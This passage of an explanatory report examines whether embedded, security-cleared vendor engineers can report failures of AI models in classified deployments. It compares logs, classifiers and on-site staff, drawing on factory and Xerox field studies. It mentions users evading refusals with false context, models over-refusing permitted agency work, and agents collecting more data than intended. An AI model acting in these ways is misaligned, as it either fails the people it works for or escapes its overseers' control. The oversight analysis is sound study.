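# Forward-deployed engineers and security-cleared vendor staff as a source of failure reports from sensitive AI deployments

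## What embedded engineers do, and where developers cannot see their models at work

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software vendor's engineer who works inside a customer's organisation, builds and fixes systems there, and reports the customer's needs back to the vendor. The data-analysis company Palantir made the role famous. Since 2025, the companies that train large AI models have been hiring FDEs heavily. They want some of them to hold security clearances and work inside defence and intelligence agencies.

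These engineers matter to AI safety because developers often cannot see how their models behave in sensitive deployments. A developer can usually check the logs when a model misbehaves in its own chatbot, but it typically has no access to logs when an intelligence agency runs the same model on a classified network. It then learns of a failure only if somebody reports it, and its own on-site staff are the obvious people to do so. How much they find out, and how much of that reaches the developer, is disputed.

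### The Palantir model

Palantir started in 2003 with software for US counterterrorism analysts, according to its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates the job title of forward-deployed engineer to 2011, when Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers, who rank rather low in most software companies. Palantir also called them "Deltas", after the US Army's Delta Force.

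The fullest account of the daily work comes from *Reflections on Palantir*, a memoir by an engineer who joined in 2015 and stayed for eight years. Palantir then had forward-deployed engineers, who typically spent three or four days a week in the customer's offices, and a product development group that rarely met customers. For his first big assignment, the memoirist moved to Toulouse for a year and worked four days a week in the Airbus factory. Airbus wanted to build its A350 aircraft faster, so the team brought work orders, missing parts and quality defects into one interface, where workers could also search for how colleagues had dealt with earlier defects. Such teams often had only four or five people, and they could give users working software within a week or two.

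The engineers then passed what they learned back to the product teams. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Palantir's chief architect Akshay Krishnaswamy on forward-deployed engineering* (2025), Krishnaswamy said that engineers spend the day in the field and the evening talking with product teams, then return to the customer two days later with a new version.

Meanwhile, field engineers wrote quick code full of workarounds, and the product group more slowly turned the recurring parts into proper tools. For example, engineers kept importing data by hand from the same few corporate systems, so the product group built an ingestion tool called Magritte. These tools eventually became Foundry, the platform that by 2024 brought in more than half of Palantir's revenue. In *Forward Deployed Engineers*, Cagan argues that the value of the whole arrangement comes from this step, in which a central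 team compares what many engineers have heard from many clients and works out what they have in common, though he says this is much easier to say than to do. Georgia Southern University's career guide *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a workaround should become a product feature once an engineer has built it for three customers.

So forward-deployed engineers have a record of bringing knowledge from the field to headquarters, but most of it concerned what customers needed, such as a missing connector or a better screen. The Palantir accounts contain little about reports of dangerous answers from the product. They also show how much the engineers depended on the customer. The memoirist recalls pilots of eight to twelve weeks in which the team spent nearly all its time negotiating for access to data that some group inside the customer's organisation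 guarded. He blames this mostly on office politics, and partly on real worry about data security.

### AI developers take up the role

The growth has been very fast. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, cites figures from the labour-market firm Lightcast: postings for forward-deployed engineers from January to August 2026 ran more than 1,000% above the same months of 2025, while tech postings as a whole grew 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had openings. (Percentages like these flatter a job title that few companies used before, and some of the growth is probably relabelling of older consulting roles.)

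On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business to place such engineers with customers, and agreed to buy the consultancy Tomoro to staff it (OpenAI, 2026). A second purchase in July brought the total to "hundreds" of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic had announced a similar venture with the investors Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI's launch.

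In *Forward deployed engineering heats up again*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely worries about the separate companies. The engineers he interviewed in 2025 still contributed to their employer's core platform. The new recruits will work for a different firm from the one that builds the models, and he expects their job to become hard to distinguish from a consultant's. Google hires its engineers directly, and in one job posting it promises that they will act as a "critical feedback loop" for its product plans. Gergely takes this to mean that they will file tickets and a few product managers may read some of them. This is an outsider's guess, but it identifies a weakness, since a report helps only if someone who receives it has the time and authority to act on it.

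OpenAI hires its own engineers for government work. Its job posting *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* is for people with an "Active TS/SCI clearance or equivalent", meaning Top Secret with access to specially protected intelligence. The engineers will work directly with defence, intelligence and other federal customers, and may travel up to half the time. Their duties include sharing "field feedback with Research and Product to influence model and product development."

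That line is the closest thing in the posting to a reporting channel, but OpenAI does not define "feedback" there, and the posting never mentions incidents, refusals or misuse. The engineers' duty to deliver "observable systems" may matter as much. In software, the term usually means systems that produce logs and measurements of their own behaviour, so an engineer may build the records that would show a failure and then leave them with the customer.

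OpenAI's job posting *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* describes projects led by forward-deployed engineers and researchers across restricted networks and several levels of classification. The person who runs them must be willing to work on site in secure facilities and should know how to apply "ongoing model monitoring". OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* is a role for cleared staff who keep security and monitoring controls running at public-sector sites. Their job is to guard against intruders, but they may well see more of the system's records than anyone else from the company. Clearance requirements are looser outside defence and intelligence. Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Federal Civilian* role involves 25–50% travel to customers, and a clearance is "not required, but a plus".

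### How people and companies get cleared

An engineer needs an agency or a cleared employer to sponsor an application for a clearance. The applicant then answers a long questionnaire about matters such as foreign contacts, money and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and government adjudicators decide whether to clear the person for information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments, and each compartment requires its own approval.

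A security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, they must also need the particular information for authorised work. An OpenAI engineer with a Top Secret clearance who is building a translation tool for one office is not entitled to see how the office next door uses the same model.

The company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. For defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to grant one. It examines who owns and controls the firm and requires clearances for its key managers. The company needs further approval to store classified material on its own premises, so a developer with ten cleared engineers at an agency might still have no room at headquarters where anyone could lawfully read a classified failure report.

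Clearances take a long time to get. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) in its lawsuit against the Department of War. OpenAI avoids the wait for individuals by asking for clearances that are already active, but this limits it to a small pool of people, most of whom have presumably worked for the government or its contractors before.

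Companies new to classified work can get stuck because they need such work to find a clearance sponsor, but need a clearance to learn what work is available. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wants to speed up clearances for startups. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan in September. A company with relevant technology would submit something like a product roadmap and could receive a low-cost prototype contract. DCSA would vet the company, and if it passed, DIU would hold the facility clearance on its behalf, probably for more than a year. The company could then join classified conversations before winning a major contract.

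DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that a faster process, which handles personnel and infrastructure requirements in parallel, had already cut the time five- or sixfold for such companies. The same reduction would shorten Anthropic's 18 months to three or four, but Moore gave no baseline, and the process is for startups and other small or non-traditional suppliers. It would let more vendors into secure facilities without changing the rules on what they may take out.

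### Where the model runs and who holds the logs

How much a developer needs its engineers to observe a model in use depends on where the model runs. The alternative is telemetry, which means automatic records of how people use a system and how it behaves. These include logged prompts, outputs, errors and the scores that a classifier (a smaller program that looks for harmful content) gives each exchange. The table orders the common arrangements from most to least visible to the developer. Contracts vary, so the middle rows describe what is usual.

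| Deployment | Who holds the logs | What the developer sees unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own hosted service | The developer, within its privacy terms | Prompts, outputs, errors, classifier scores |
| Hosted service without retained logs | The customer, if it keeps any | Live classifier results and usage totals |
| Government cloud, for unclassified work | The agency, or the cloud company on its behalf | What the contract provides, often little beyond usage totals |
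| Classified cloud run by a partner | The agency and the partner | Nothing directly |
| Air-gapped network | The customer alone | Nothing |

A developer can run its full set of classifiers, filters and monitoring on its own service. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. Some business customers, however, insist that the developer delete their prompts once the model has replied. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer cannot go back a month later to see whether an odd answer was part of a pattern.

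Government clouds are commercial data centres that meet federal security standards. In June 2025 the Department of War and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian agencies, authorised Claude for work at "FedRAMP High" and at the department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the top grades for unclassified data and for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The grades certify that a service protects data well, but they do not determine whether the developer may read the logs.

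The court record is most useful for the classified tier, because the parties disputed whether Anthropic had access to its models there. In early 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The department justified the label partly by saying that Anthropic might have a back door into models already in service. It later backed away from that claim, and the court ruled for Anthropic on most counts.

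The facts that came out concern Claude Gov, a version for national security users that the department has run through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic supplies the model and does little else in the deployment. It cannot view the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the customer has it. Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. The scores stay with the customer, where a cleared engineer with the right permissions might see them but Anthropic's own monitoring team cannot.

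Most of this evidence comes from declarations by Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to show how little access it had. But the government had an equally strong incentive to contradict them and did not, so I would treat them as reliable for this one developer and customer.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, and nothing leaves it unless someone moves it out by an approved route. Classified clouds are generally cut off from the internet too, but a partner's staff run them and may notice trouble. When the customer runs a network alone, there is no outside operator to ask. Getting information out is harder than getting software in. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it could deliver its software to air-gapped sites at effectively the same rate as to the cloud, so delivery is fairly manageable, at least for a company that has spent years on it.

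An engineer on site can also fix less in a language model than in Palantir's product. A Palantir engineer who found a fault could often rewrite the code. An AI developer's engineer can change the instructions a model receives, the documents it can search and the tools it can use, but not the model itself. The court noted that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. If the fault lies in the model, the developer has to fix it through training, and the people who do that training have to know about it.

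### What counts as failure information

Failure information is evidence that a model erred, wrongly refused a request, was misused or acted outside its instructions, with enough detail for the developer to act on. This excludes vague complaints such as "The analysts say it has been unreliable lately." A developer would want the prompt or a close approximation of it, the output, the model version, the tools and documents the model had, and what a correct response would have been.

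The most familiar failures are wrong answers, such as a mistranslated name or a summary that reverses a report's conclusion. Only someone who knows the right answer can notice them, and that is usually a user rather than the engineer.

Wrongful refusals are easier to spot, since the user gets nothing and complains. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency and outside partners to allow the uses that the CDC's mission called for. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which suggests that the ordinary models had refused some classified work.

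Misuse means using the model for something the developer's terms forbid. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these limits purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Misuse is also the only kind of failure whose definition the developer and customer may dispute. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and under such a contract an engineer who reported lawful surveillance would be reporting a permitted use.

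Unintended actions arise when the model works as an agent, using tools and taking steps on its own. It might delete a file, message the wrong person or search a database nobody asked it to search. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised with the department the possibility that a model on surveillance work could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The final output may still look good, so only a record of the model's steps would reveal the extra collection.

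Some harm appears only later. Code that a model wrote in March may fail in October, and a slight bias in how it ranks sales leads or job applicants may show up only across thousands of cases. By then the engineer who set up the system may have moved to another customer, and whoever discovers the damage may not connect it with the model.

There are three main views on how to monitor models that developers cannot see at work. One is that cleared staff on site keep the developer informed, an argument OpenAI has made for its 2026 contract with the Department of War. Another is that these staff see too little to be relied on. The third is that the customer holds the logs and should monitor the model itself. The disagreement is about how much of the model's use an engineer sees, whether secrecy rules and contracts allow the engineer to report it, whether the engineer and the employer have reason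 to pass reports on, and whether any number of these reports can replace the logs.

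## The case that cleared engineers keep the developer informed

OpenAI has made the most prominent version of this case. On 27 February 2026 it agreed with the Department of War to run its models on classified networks. It published an account of the terms the next day and added to the terms on 2 March. The department had just fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, so OpenAI had to explain how it would serve the same customer and still know whether its own limits were being followed, and it gave cleared staff as part of the answer.

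### What OpenAI's agreement provides

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". To keep the department within these limits, OpenAI will run the models only in the cloud, operate its own safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring around a model) and have cleared people working with the department. If OpenAI learned of a violation, it could also terminate the contract.

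Cloud-only deployment means the models run in data centres and never on "edge" devices such as drones, where a model might be out of contact altogether. Requests then pass through a system where OpenAI can run checks, although running in the cloud doesn't reveal failures by itself.

The safety stack should reveal some kinds of misuse. OpenAI says it will be able to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier is good at flagging requests of a type that somebody anticipated, such as a batch of queries about named Americans. Refusals could also be informative. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refused a task. A cluster of refusals would then suggest either attempted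 misuse or an overcautious model, and someone would have to read the requests to tell which. But a classifier built to detect surveillance will not flag ordinary errors, such as a mistranslated place name.

Even so, this is more than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, whose risk scores stayed with the customer. The scores that OpenAI's classifiers give to classified prompts would presumably also stay on the classified network, where only cleared people can read them. If so, OpenAI can learn from the safety stack only to the extent that it has cleared staff to read the results.

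The agreement covers these staff in one sentence. OpenAI promises cleared forward-deployed engineers "helping the government", with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study whether models do what people intend. Pairing the two is the best feature of the plan, because an engineer who builds tools for an agency will hear that something went wrong, and a researcher can better judge whether the fault lies in the instructions, the documents or the model itself. The researcher also probably knows who at OpenAI could retrain the model. OpenAI says its researchers will "help improve systems over time", the closest it comes to promising that their findings will reach the people who train models. Elsewhere it describes its personnel as "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so it seems to have been thinking more about misuse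 than about ordinary errors.

The additions of 2 March tightened the ban on domestic surveillance to cover deliberate tracking of Americans through commercially bought data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, so engineers under this deal will not learn how NSA analysts use a model. The department planned a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. The group might pass on general lessons about failures, but it seems a poor place to discuss a single bad answer.

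OpenAI leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement. It does not say how many engineers or researchers there will be, whether they will sit with users or visit, or whom they will report to. It also does not say whether they are entitled to read prompts and outputs or will see only what an official shows them. "In the loop" is vague too. In weapons policy, the phrase usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens, but researchers could hardly approve every prompt. Here it could mean a daily review of flagged exchanges or a monthly call.

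Press coverage from the launch does not show how many OpenAI staff arrived or what access they got. Smith's *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (2026) reported that the engineers and researchers would stay involved to help ensure compliance, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the company would build safeguards to make its models behave as they should. Both accounts date from the first days and rest on OpenAI's own description of its plans. Smith also reported that GenAI.mil, the department's separate platform for unclassified work, passed 1 million users within two months. The classified deployment will have far fewer users, but a handful of engineers could still work alongside only a small share of them.

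Amodei was among the agreement's critics, but there is a good argument for the idea behind the staffing clause, regardless of how well OpenAI drafted it.

### What an engineer could learn that the logs leave out

Suppose an analyst uses a model to summarise field reports, and it merges two men who share a surname into one person. The log records her prompt, the documents and a fluent summary, and nothing in it looks wrong. She spots the mistake because she has followed the case for years and knows that one of the men was in prison at the time. That fact may not be in any document the model received. A developer with complete logs would have no way to tell that the summary was false.

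The log also doesn't show what the analyst does with the summary. She might correct it, or she might miss the error and send the summary to a commander who acts on it. The log would be the same in both cases, even though the difference matters in judging how serious the fault is.

Over the next few weeks she adapts. She keeps a private list of names to paste into each prompt, or she stops using the tool for anything with names in it. In the logs, a developer would see some oddly long prompts or a drop in use, which could have many explanations. An engineer who works down the corridor can ask her why, and may also hear a month later that another office planned an operation around the wrong man.

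The engineer cannot share the example with a model trainer who lacks a clearance, but can share it with a cleared researcher who needs it for authorised work. That researcher might then write an unclassified test, using invented names, that provokes the same mistake. If a reviewer agrees to release the test, OpenAI's training staff could use it without learning what the original reports said.

The government engineers OpenAI wants should be able to recognise such a fault, since it looks for people who understand "how model behavior affects product experience" and who "spot risks early". The argument requires only that engineers learn some important things the developer could not get from records, not that they see every failure. Whether field engineers do this is an empirical question that researchers have studied in other industries.

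### Twenty-seven faults in two factory machines

MIT innovation researchers von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*. One used a laser to inspect the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other was a robot arm that placed components on the dots. By the time of the study, the first inspection machine had been in service for about 18 months and the first robot arm for about two years. The researchers counted 27 problems that had come up in the factory, that people thought serious enough to repair, and whose cause someone had found.

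Of these, 22 had surprised both the users and the developers, and factory staff were the first to notice every one. In one case, the robot arm's camera sometimes failed to find the metal patterns on a board. The developers had tested it on green sample boards from the plant, but some boards in the factory were light yellow. The factory staff had always known that the colour varied but had never mentioned it because they did not know the developers would care.

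The researchers then asked where the information that would have prevented each surprise had been when the engineers designed the machine:

| Where the information was at the design stage | Surprises |
| --- | --- |
| In the factory, unknown to the designers | 5 |
| Known to the designers, who did not see that it mattered | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: users created it later by changing what they did or wanted | 5 |
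| Nowhere yet: other staff created it later by changing something nearby | 2 |

The ten cases in the second row are the most useful for the argument about logs, because more data would not have helped. For example, the designers of the robot arm knew that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have brought it under rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid off the rounded dabs of paste. AI developers are in a similar position when they test a model on unclassified stand-ins for documents they cannot have.

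The seven cases in the last two rows suggest that an engineer has to stay after installation. In one of them, engineers working on another step made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner, and the laser began to read the metal underneath as the surface. An agency that changes the format of its reports could disrupt a model in much the same way. Most mismatches that existed from the start appeared within a month of installation, while problems that arose from the users' own learning appeared later. An engineer who sets up a system and leaves after four weeks would miss many of these later problems.

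The study counted only faults that somebody had noticed and diagnosed, and according to a later paper on the same machines, each change in the sample responded to a problem that users had recognised. The finding that factory staff noticed all the surprises first is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases, and the figures don't show how many faults went unseen.

The later paper, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), is the best reply to the objection that users who notice faults could report them while the developer keeps its engineers at home. It follows what engineers did after users complained, drawing mainly on interviews of three to six hours with the technician and the engineer responsible for each machine. The engineer could understand the problem without seeing it in only 2 of the 27 cases. Engineers moved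 their work between laboratory and plant 61 times in all, although each move took two or three hours of driving.

One user complained repeatedly that the robot arm was "drifting", with components landing increasingly far from their marks. The engineer tried to solve the problem by telephone and decided that the users must be programming the machine wrongly, which they denied. When he finally visited, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data," he told the researchers. Anyone in the plant could have seen the loose screws, but the users were watching the parts and had no clear idea of how the machine should look.

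That is fairly strong support for placing a vendor's engineer near the users. When an analyst complains that the model "has been unreliable lately," someone who knows how the model works might spot a cut-off document or an outdated instruction within minutes. But it supports having engineers and users work together more than relying on an engineer alone, because the users noticed the symptom and the engineer found the cause.

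### Information that is costly to move

Von Hippel (1994) had earlier given a more general explanation in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use, so stickiness depends on the recipient as well as on the information. It can be high because people cannot put what they know into words, because the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or because nobody can say in advance which details matter and the only safe course would be to move everything. He cites a study by the economist David Teece of 26 international technology transfers between firms that were cooperating fully. Moving the know-how took between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost, with an average of 19%.

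When information is sticky, von Hippel expects problem-solving to move to where that information is held. If two places each hold part of it, he expects people to go back and forth between them. This fits the AI case well, since the agency knows what a right answer looks like and the developer knows how the model works. Secrecy makes information far stickier for some recipients than for others. A cleared researcher has to go to a secure room to see a classified example, while an uncleared colleague effectively cannot see it at all.

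But von Hippel says the back-and-forth saves effort only if what people carry between the two places is easier to move than the knowledge behind it. The factory engineers could put their test results on a disk and drive home. In a classified deployment, the equivalent is a prompt with its output, which may be just as restricted as the documents it came from. An engineer could take out a sanitised description instead, but then someone has to decide which details matter before anyone knows the cause. If the factory engineers had worked that way, they might well have left out the colour of the circuit boards.

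### Xerox technicians and the Eureka system

The manufacturer in the MIT studies owned both the laboratories and the plants. Xerox's repair technicians were more like forward-deployed engineers in one respect, since they worked for the vendor and spent their days with its customers. According to Books In Progress, the anthropologist Julian Orr joined Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in 1979 to give technical support and had begun studying the technicians by 1984.

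The main conclusion of Orr's book on technicians, as Geiger (2008) summarises it in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, is that they look after a three-way relationship between themselves, the customers and the machines. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, draws on fifteen years of such research to give examples of what this involves. In one, a copier began to print very faint pages. The technician could find no cause, changed the toner as a last resort, and was unhappy that this worked. Then a user came in and mentioned that he had refilled the toner bottle himself. He had used toner for a different machine, in which all the electrical charges run the other way. No record of the copier's internal state would have shown that he had done this.

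Another copier model could copy onto card, as the company had promised, for only about a month. Then its feeder wore down and card jammed, though ordinary paper still went through well. A test on delivery would have missed the problem, but the technicians knew about it because they had to explain it to customers.

So the technicians learned much that the designers did not know. Yet Orr found that Xerox had never learned to connect the technicians' work to the designers'. Channels for this existed on paper, but the technicians believed that nobody listened, and Orr saw little evidence that they were wrong. He suggests that the company's preference for control was partly to blame. He also thinks the two groups may have understood the machines too differently, because designers know how a copier should behave and technicians know how it behaves in use. This is the strongest evidence in these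 studies against the view that on-site staff keep a developer informed, because Xerox employed the technicians itself and no secrecy law stopped them from sharing what they had learned from thousands of customers, yet the company still made poor use of that knowledge.

Technicians did pass knowledge to one another, largely by telling what Orr called war stories about difficult repairs. Xerox's researchers tried to build on this with Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote for other technicians. Whalen and Bobrow (2011) recall in *Communal knowledge sharing* that Eureka grew out of an artificial intelligence project, in which they first built an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, to help technicians diagnose faults. They then saw in the field that technicians mostly needed help with problems that no standard solution fixed. Eureka began in France and spread to Canada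 and the United States, and technical specialists had to approve each tip.

Orr, who had advised on Eureka, watched technicians use it in Montreal and Vancouver. Almost all of them said it had helped them, but only about 20% had ever written a tip. He thought this was more because writing is difficult than because they were unwilling. A technician who has serviced one model for ten years finds his own methods unremarkable and doesn't see which parts of his work would be new to others. Experience in explaining things may help, since many of the tip writers Orr met had been specialists whose job was to advise other technicians. This could be somewhat encouraging for OpenAI, whose engineers presumably write reports more readily than copier technicians did.

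On one visit, Orr saw a technician solve a puzzling fault caused by a customer's originals. The technician wrote it up that evening. He said they would never have understood it without meeting the user and seeing the originals.

However, even a good tip leaves out context. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, compared Orr's work with later accounts of Eureka and found that the stories had shrunk to entries with a problem, a cause and a solution. The entries left out the history of the particular machine and everything about the customer. Cox worked only from published accounts and does not deny that Eureka saved Xerox money. But a sanitised report of an AI failure would have to leave out the same things, and would probably leave out more about the same fault.

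### How far the comparison goes

AI deployments share the features that made field engineers useful in these cases. The developer cannot reproduce the customer's environment, that environment keeps changing, and users describe faults in terms that only someone who knows the product can interpret.

Faults are easier to see in physical machines than in language models. When a robot arm drops a component or a copier prints faint pages, someone has to call for help. The model that merged two men with the same surname produced a tidy summary, so the analyst might never have complained and the engineer would have had nothing to investigate. Physical faults also tend to persist until the engineer arrives, while a language model may answer correctly the second time. An engineer without a record of the first exchange would then have little to examine, so on-site staff need access to logs to do this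 job well.

The largest difference is that the Xerox technicians and the factory engineers were free to talk. The technicians swapped stories over lunch. In an experiment that began in 1991, Xerox gave the technicians in one district radios so they could consult each other during repairs. After six months, those technicians said the radios had helped with diagnosis and with training newcomers. The factory engineers could take data, broken parts and half-formed ideas to anyone. One got the idea for a repair when he happened to run into a colleague from another company who was carrying an unusual circuit board.

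In the case that took the most trips, an engineer moved between plant and laboratory seven times before she traced and fixed a slow drift in the laser machine's readings. She made progress after showing her results to experts at an outside laboratory, who suggested a new test. The test led her to a worn coupling, which she took to a mechanical specialist. An engineer on a classified network could show the data to such people only if they already had the right clearances and someone had approved their need to know. Talking to OpenAI's cleared researchers would replace some of these conversations, but OpenAI would have to choose the researchers before anyone knew what the fault was.

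## The case that they see too little to be relied on

The sceptics' case comes from a broader argument over whether AI developers should accept classified military work on the terms offered in 2026. On the day OpenAI signed its agreement, Dario Amodei attacked it in a message to his staff. Two months later, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse a similar deal. Neither protest was mainly about forward-deployed engineers, so it isn't always clear which objections apply to them.

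### Amodei's memo

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told more than 2,000 employees in a written message on 27 February that safeguards like OpenAI's "don't have zero efficacy" but are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The news site The Information published the message on 4 March.

Amodei's reason is that a model working from a prompt and perhaps some documents cannot determine whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the records describe Americans or foreigners, or whether customers consented to share the data or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways". He added that users can often get round a model's refusals simply by giving it false information about the data.

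An analyst might upload 50,000 phone-location records and ask a model who visited a certain building. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phones were in a foreign port, but it may be the domestic surveillance that OpenAI's terms forbid if they were in Ohio and the records came from a data broker. The prompt could be the same in both cases, so the model, a classifier reading the prompt, and someone at headquarters reading the logs would all have trouble telling them apart.

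An engineer on site might do better, because she may have built the connection that brings in the records and would then know where they came from. This part of Amodei's argument therefore counts against relying on refusals and classifiers and is, if anything, a reason to have people there as well.

In the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the memo, in *AI 158: The Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic already used forward-deployed engineers in the way OpenAI was planning to, and warns that they can cover only a small fraction of queries. The paraphrase gives no figure, and the passages of the memo that The Decoder quotes do not mention engineers. If the paraphrase is accurate, the warning deserves attention because Claude Gov was then, by Mowshowitz's account, the only large language model in service on classified networks, and no other developer had comparable experience.

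Amodei also said Palantir had offered a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir believed Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, who needed something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them". OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence projects, according to The Decoder's source, but the same suspicion could apply to cleared staff, because having a few trusted colleagues "in the loop" might reassure everyone at headquarters without telling them much.

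Amodei was writing about a competitor, within hours of the government's announcement that it would drop his company. He apologised for the tone on 5 March, and said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the post was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw any specific technical point. OpenAI had tightened its surveillance terms since he wrote, but this did not change what a model can infer from a prompt. The 80% figure has no method behind it and deserves little weight, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

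### The Google employees' letter

In April 2026, Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified systems. It had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "all lawful uses". AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that on 27 April more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the deal. One organiser called classified workloads "by definition opaque". Employees said nobody could technically enforce the proposed safeguards, because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

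The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* quotes a letter whose signatories argued that Google would be unable to monitor or limit the use of its models on air-gapped networks. Unless Google refused all classified work, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The article also quotes one signatory, the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, who was especially worried about AI agents because they can act so independently. She said supplying them was like handing over a powerful tool while "giving up on any kind of control on its usage".

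Google signed the deal anyway. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). She quotes Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, as saying Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

The signatories said that refusing classified work was the only way to "guarantee" that Google would not become associated with such harms. No number of engineers could guarantee that, but a developer can learn a lot about its model's failures even if it might not learn about all of them. Even if Google sent cleared engineers to the Pentagon, most of the signatories would know no more than before, because the engineers could not lawfully tell uncleared colleagues what they saw.

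The phrase "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" combines a complaint about knowledge, which matters for failure reporting, with one about power, which matters for control over use. A developer can have one without the other. A filter that blocks forbidden requests on a classified network gives the developer some control even if nobody outside learns what it blocked. An engineer who hears that the model has confused two men with the same surname may have no authority to stop anyone from acting on the mistake.

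The sceptics argue that embedded staff see only a small share of use, that the customer chooses what they see, and that they can report but not stop anything.

### They see only a small share of use

The objection that they see too little applies mainly to engineers as a source of failure reports. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agency sends a model 100,000 prompts a day and that ten engineers each read 50 exchanges picked at random, or 0.5% of the total between them. If the model makes a certain serious mistake once in every 10,000 prompts, it makes it ten times a day, and the engineers have about a 5% chance of reading an example on any one day. That rises to about 63% over 20 working days and about 87% over 40. If the mistake happens only once, they have a 0.5% chance of reading it.

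So even a tiny random sample will probably turn up a common fault within a month or two, but will almost always miss a rare one. The calculation also assumes that the engineers recognise the mistake when they read it, which is optimistic if they don't know the subject.

Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about misuse. He presumes that the engineers are not there to catch any given violation. If the department broke the limits often, the engineers would eventually notice, and the prospect of being caught could be enough to deter it. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but deterrence does not prevent honest errors, such as a model's mistranslations.

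A better reply is that engineers can read selectively rather than at random. Mowshowitz points out that they can look when a classifier is triggered, and users can bring them the answers that went wrong, as the factory staff did in von Hippel and Tyre's study. Half a percent of use could contain much of what a developer most needs to know if it consists of flagged requests and users' complaints.

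However, it would still leave out a large class of failures, the plausible wrong answers that nobody checks. These trigger neither a flag nor a complaint, so adding more engineers who wait for one would not help. Someone would have to take ordinary exchanges that drew no complaints and compare the answers with the facts. OpenAI has not said whether its cleared researchers will do this.

### They see what the customer chooses to show

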